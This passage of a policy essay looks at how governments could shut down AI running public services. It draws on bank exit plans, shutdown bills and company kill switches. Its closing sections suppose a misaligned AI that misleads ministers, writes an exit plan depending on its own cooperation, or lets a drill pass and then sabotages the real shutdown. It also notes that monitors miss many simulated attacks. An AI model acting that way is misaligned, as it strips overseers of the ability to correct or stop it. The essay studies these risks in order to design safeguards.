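Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks that buy technology for a critical or important function to have an exit strategy. A bank must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. It must also identify alternatives, plan how to move its data, and sufficiently test its exit plans.

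A plan like this takes staff time and requires the bank to keep its data in a form that others can use. But it can save money even if the bank never leaves. In the earlier example of the benefits office, switching from supplier A to supplier B cost $9 million, so A could overcharge by that much over three years. An exit plan that halved the switching cost would reduce the possible overcharge by $4.5 million.

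Two features of banks' exit plans would cause problems if governments copied them for AI-run services. Contracts for critical functions must include a transition period in which the old supplier keeps providing the service. This is sensible when a bank is leaving over price, but it would keep a misaligned AI in place while people prepared its replacement. Many banks could also name the same backup supplier, which might be unable to take them all at once. Government agencies could do the same, and the government would need to read their exit plans together to notice.

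Westminster Brief reports a warning from a House of Lords debate that sensitive government departments "cannot credibly switch suppliers". The speaker was worried about American companies rather than misaligned AI, but a tested exit plan would help with both.

### Why people doubt a promise not to rescue

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the basic difficulty in 1977. A government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it says it will never build flood defences there. People build anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once they are up. The announcement fails because the government's best choice changes after people have acted.

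Large banks pose the same problem. A government may promise never to rescue one, but letting it collapse could stop payments and bring down other banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators therefore required the largest banks to have resolution plans, which set out how the authorities could deal with a failing bank while keeping its vital services running. Banks also had to issue debt that the authorities could cancel or turn into shares, so that investors would bear the losses.

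Switzerland had such a plan for Credit Suisse, its second largest bank, but the authorities did not use it when customers and investors lost confidence in March 2023. Instead, they announced on 19 March that the bank's larger rival, UBS, would buy it for about 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote. It also guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses and 100 billion francs of central bank loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said afterwards that following the plan would have been legal but would have done considerable economic damage.

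No country had ever put a bank of that size through such a process, and ministers had one weekend to choose between an untested plan and a willing buyer. The promise was still partly kept. Shareholders lost most of their money, and holders of one class of bonds lost about 16 billion francs. UBS gave up the guarantees that August, and taxpayers lost nothing. But a bank that had expected the authorities not to use their plan would have been right.

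The European authorities did use their powers on Spain's Banco Popular in June 2017. They wiped out its shareholders and junior bondholders and sold it to Santander for one euro, and its branches opened as usual the next morning. Popular was much smaller than Credit Suisse, and a buyer was ready. The threat to investors was believable because carrying it out hardly affected customers.

Britain adopted similar planning for its own suppliers after the contractor Carillion collapsed. Its *Outsourcing Playbook* of February 2019 introduced "living wills", in which suppliers of critical services give the government the information it would need to keep those services running if the supplier failed. The next month Interserve, another large contractor, went into administration. Its lenders took over the business the same day, services continued and the government did not bail it out. The rules were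 only weeks old, so they can't have contributed much to this outcome.

British ministers have to keep a promise to let the company fail while paying to continue its work, as they did with Carillion, which is narrower than a promise to accept disruption. The equivalent for an AI would be a promise to switch off the model but keep the ambulances running. Ministers could keep that promise only if they had a working fallback, so committing to it works best after they have made a shutdown less disruptive.

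### Making shutdown the default

A law could also end the AI's authority over each service every year unless a minister renewed it, and allow renewal only if the service had passed a drill in which it ran without the AI. If ministers did nothing, the AI would then lose its authority rather than run until someone stopped it.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. All countries with access to such chips would need to coordinate, and engineers would have to harden the licensing system against attempts to bypass it.

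An expiry date is a weak commitment, because a parliament can extend it at the last minute. But someone would have to propose the extension and explain why the service had failed its drill. Unlike the pledge, an expiry date also wouldn't push ministers into a shutdown that did more harm than it prevented.

### What shutdown laws require

Laws and bills on shutting down AI differ in who must be able to stop it and what they must do about the disruption.

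| Text | Who must act | Stopping the AI | Disruption caused by stopping | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developer | Must be able to do it promptly | Must take it into account | Not required |
| Montana's SB 212, as introduced | Organisation using the AI | Must be able to return to human control | Must consider it | Required, with tests |
| Montana's law, as enacted in 2025 | Organisation using the AI | No duty | Not mentioned | Not required |
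| British MPs' proposal, 2026 | Data centre operator, on a minister's order | Must comply in an emergency | Not mentioned | Not required |
| British government's proposal, 2026 | Organisation using a supplier's product | Minister may order removal | Order must be proportionate | Minister may require steps to limit the effects |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping the model's training, the model itself, and every version of it that the developer controlled. "When enacting" one, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the developer might not know which ambulance services used its model, and the bill did not require anyone to prepare a substitute. Developers also had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would shut a model down, which mildly committed them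 to doing so.

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) began with almost the same wording on disruption, but applied it to the organisation that used the AI. Whoever ran an AI-controlled power station, for example, had to be able to "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". They also had to have a fallback, test it, and show that they could keep operating without the AI. Of these texts, the bill came closest to addressing premise 2 of the argument.

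The Montana Legislature struck out all three of those duties and replaced the words "shutdown capabilities" in the bill's title with "a risk management policy". The law in force, the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires operators only to write a reasonable policy that considers recognised standards, and they write it after the AI is already running. A plan prepared under federal rules also counts. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* calls the change a softening, but that understates it, because an operator could comply and still have no way of running the plant without its AI.

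*“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, an amendment proposed by the British Labour MP Alex Sobel (2026), would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a "catastrophic risk". Large-scale disruption to essential services would count as such a risk, and so could justify a shutdown. More than ten MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* by ControlAI, a campaign group that worked on it.

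The power would be of little use against the AI in the running example, because steering contracts to favoured suppliers and misleading ministers are probably not catastrophic. The amendment would also require regular emergency exercises, but these would only check that data centres could receive the order and carry it out. The data centres could pass every exercise even if the ambulance service had no plan for working without the AI.

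ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes a version of the idea that Lord Clement-Jones brought to the House of Lords. The government opposed it. A spokesperson said that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The objection is fair if the danger is a foreign company's superintelligence, but it doesn't apply to an AI misusing its control of Britain's pension payments.

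The government's own amendments to the same bill may be more useful for withdrawing an AI from one service. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) includes a power to make providers of essential services remove or disable a supplier's product that threatens national security. Each order must be proportionate and allow a reasonable time to comply. It may include measures to protect the service, which could mean preparing a fallback first. But an AI that merely wasted public money might not threaten national security. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

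### Whether a duty to weigh disruption weakens the power to stop

A sensible minister would consider the harm from a shutdown whether or not the law required it. The California and Montana duties apply "when enacting" a shutdown, which suggests they concern how to carry it out. A developer could meet them by warning hospitals an hour beforehand, or by first stopping the services that are easiest to replace.

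The duty could still do some damage. Both bills mention the disruption from shutting an AI down, but neither requires anyone to consider the harm from leaving it running. A cautious company lawyer might therefore ask for a study of the disruption before anyone switched the AI off, and a supplier that wanted to keep its contract could sue over a study that was too brief. Delay would help a misaligned AI, and so would a study that relied on the AI's own estimates.

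The words "as appropriate" leave so much discretion that the duty alone would probably weaken the power only slightly. The duty would matter most where nobody had prepared a substitute, because anyone assessing the disruption honestly would then expect it to be terrible. Montana's first draft dealt with this by requiring a fallback as well. California's bill had the developer consider the disruption during the emergency, when it was too late to reduce it. A better law would require the organisation using the AI to estimate the disruption every year and reduce it, and would let officials act at once in an emergency.

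### Emergency stops that companies control

AI companies have been building their own emergency stops. Since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to read the agents' reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour, Axios reports. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe problems.

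The 30-minute rule makes stopping the default, which is acceptable when a false alarm means only some lost research. In the running example, half an hour without ambulance dispatch does about 0.2 units of harm. A false alarm every month would do 2.5 units of harm a year, unless people could take the calls in the meantime.

An emergency stop also depends on somebody noticing the problem. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten runs and missed 20 in all ten. Slow misconduct in a benefits office might be even harder to spot, since a single biased recommendation can look like an ordinary one.

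Salesforce sells a more selective product called Agent Kill Switch. An operator can use it to stop one request, one agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. This could help a government withdraw an AI from one function at a time. The company says the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it.

The companies control these stops. If an ambulance service used OpenAI's model, a responder at OpenAI might pause the model without knowing that patients were waiting. Even a government that trusted its AI completely would need a fallback in case its supplier had doubts about the AI and paused it.

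### When the AI writes its own exit plan

An agency might well ask its AI to design the fallback, because by then the AI would know the work best. But an AI that wanted to avoid being shut down could write a plan that depended on its own cooperation, such as one that relied on it to export a list of claimants on the day of the shutdown. The earlier example of advice against a paper payment scheme involved the same conflict of interest.

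The agency can test the plan without judging the AI's motives. It can give the plan to the clerks who would have to use it, disconnect the AI and see whether the payments go out. If they don't, the plan needs fixing, whether the fault was deliberate or not.

A careful AI could let the drill succeed and then sabotage the real shutdown. The clerks should therefore rehearse with the copy of the records they would use in an emergency, which should be stored where the AI cannot change it. They should also check a sample of its entries against bank statements or letters from claimants, because the AI may have supplied the records. At a benefits office, two or three clerks could check a few hundred entries in about a week.
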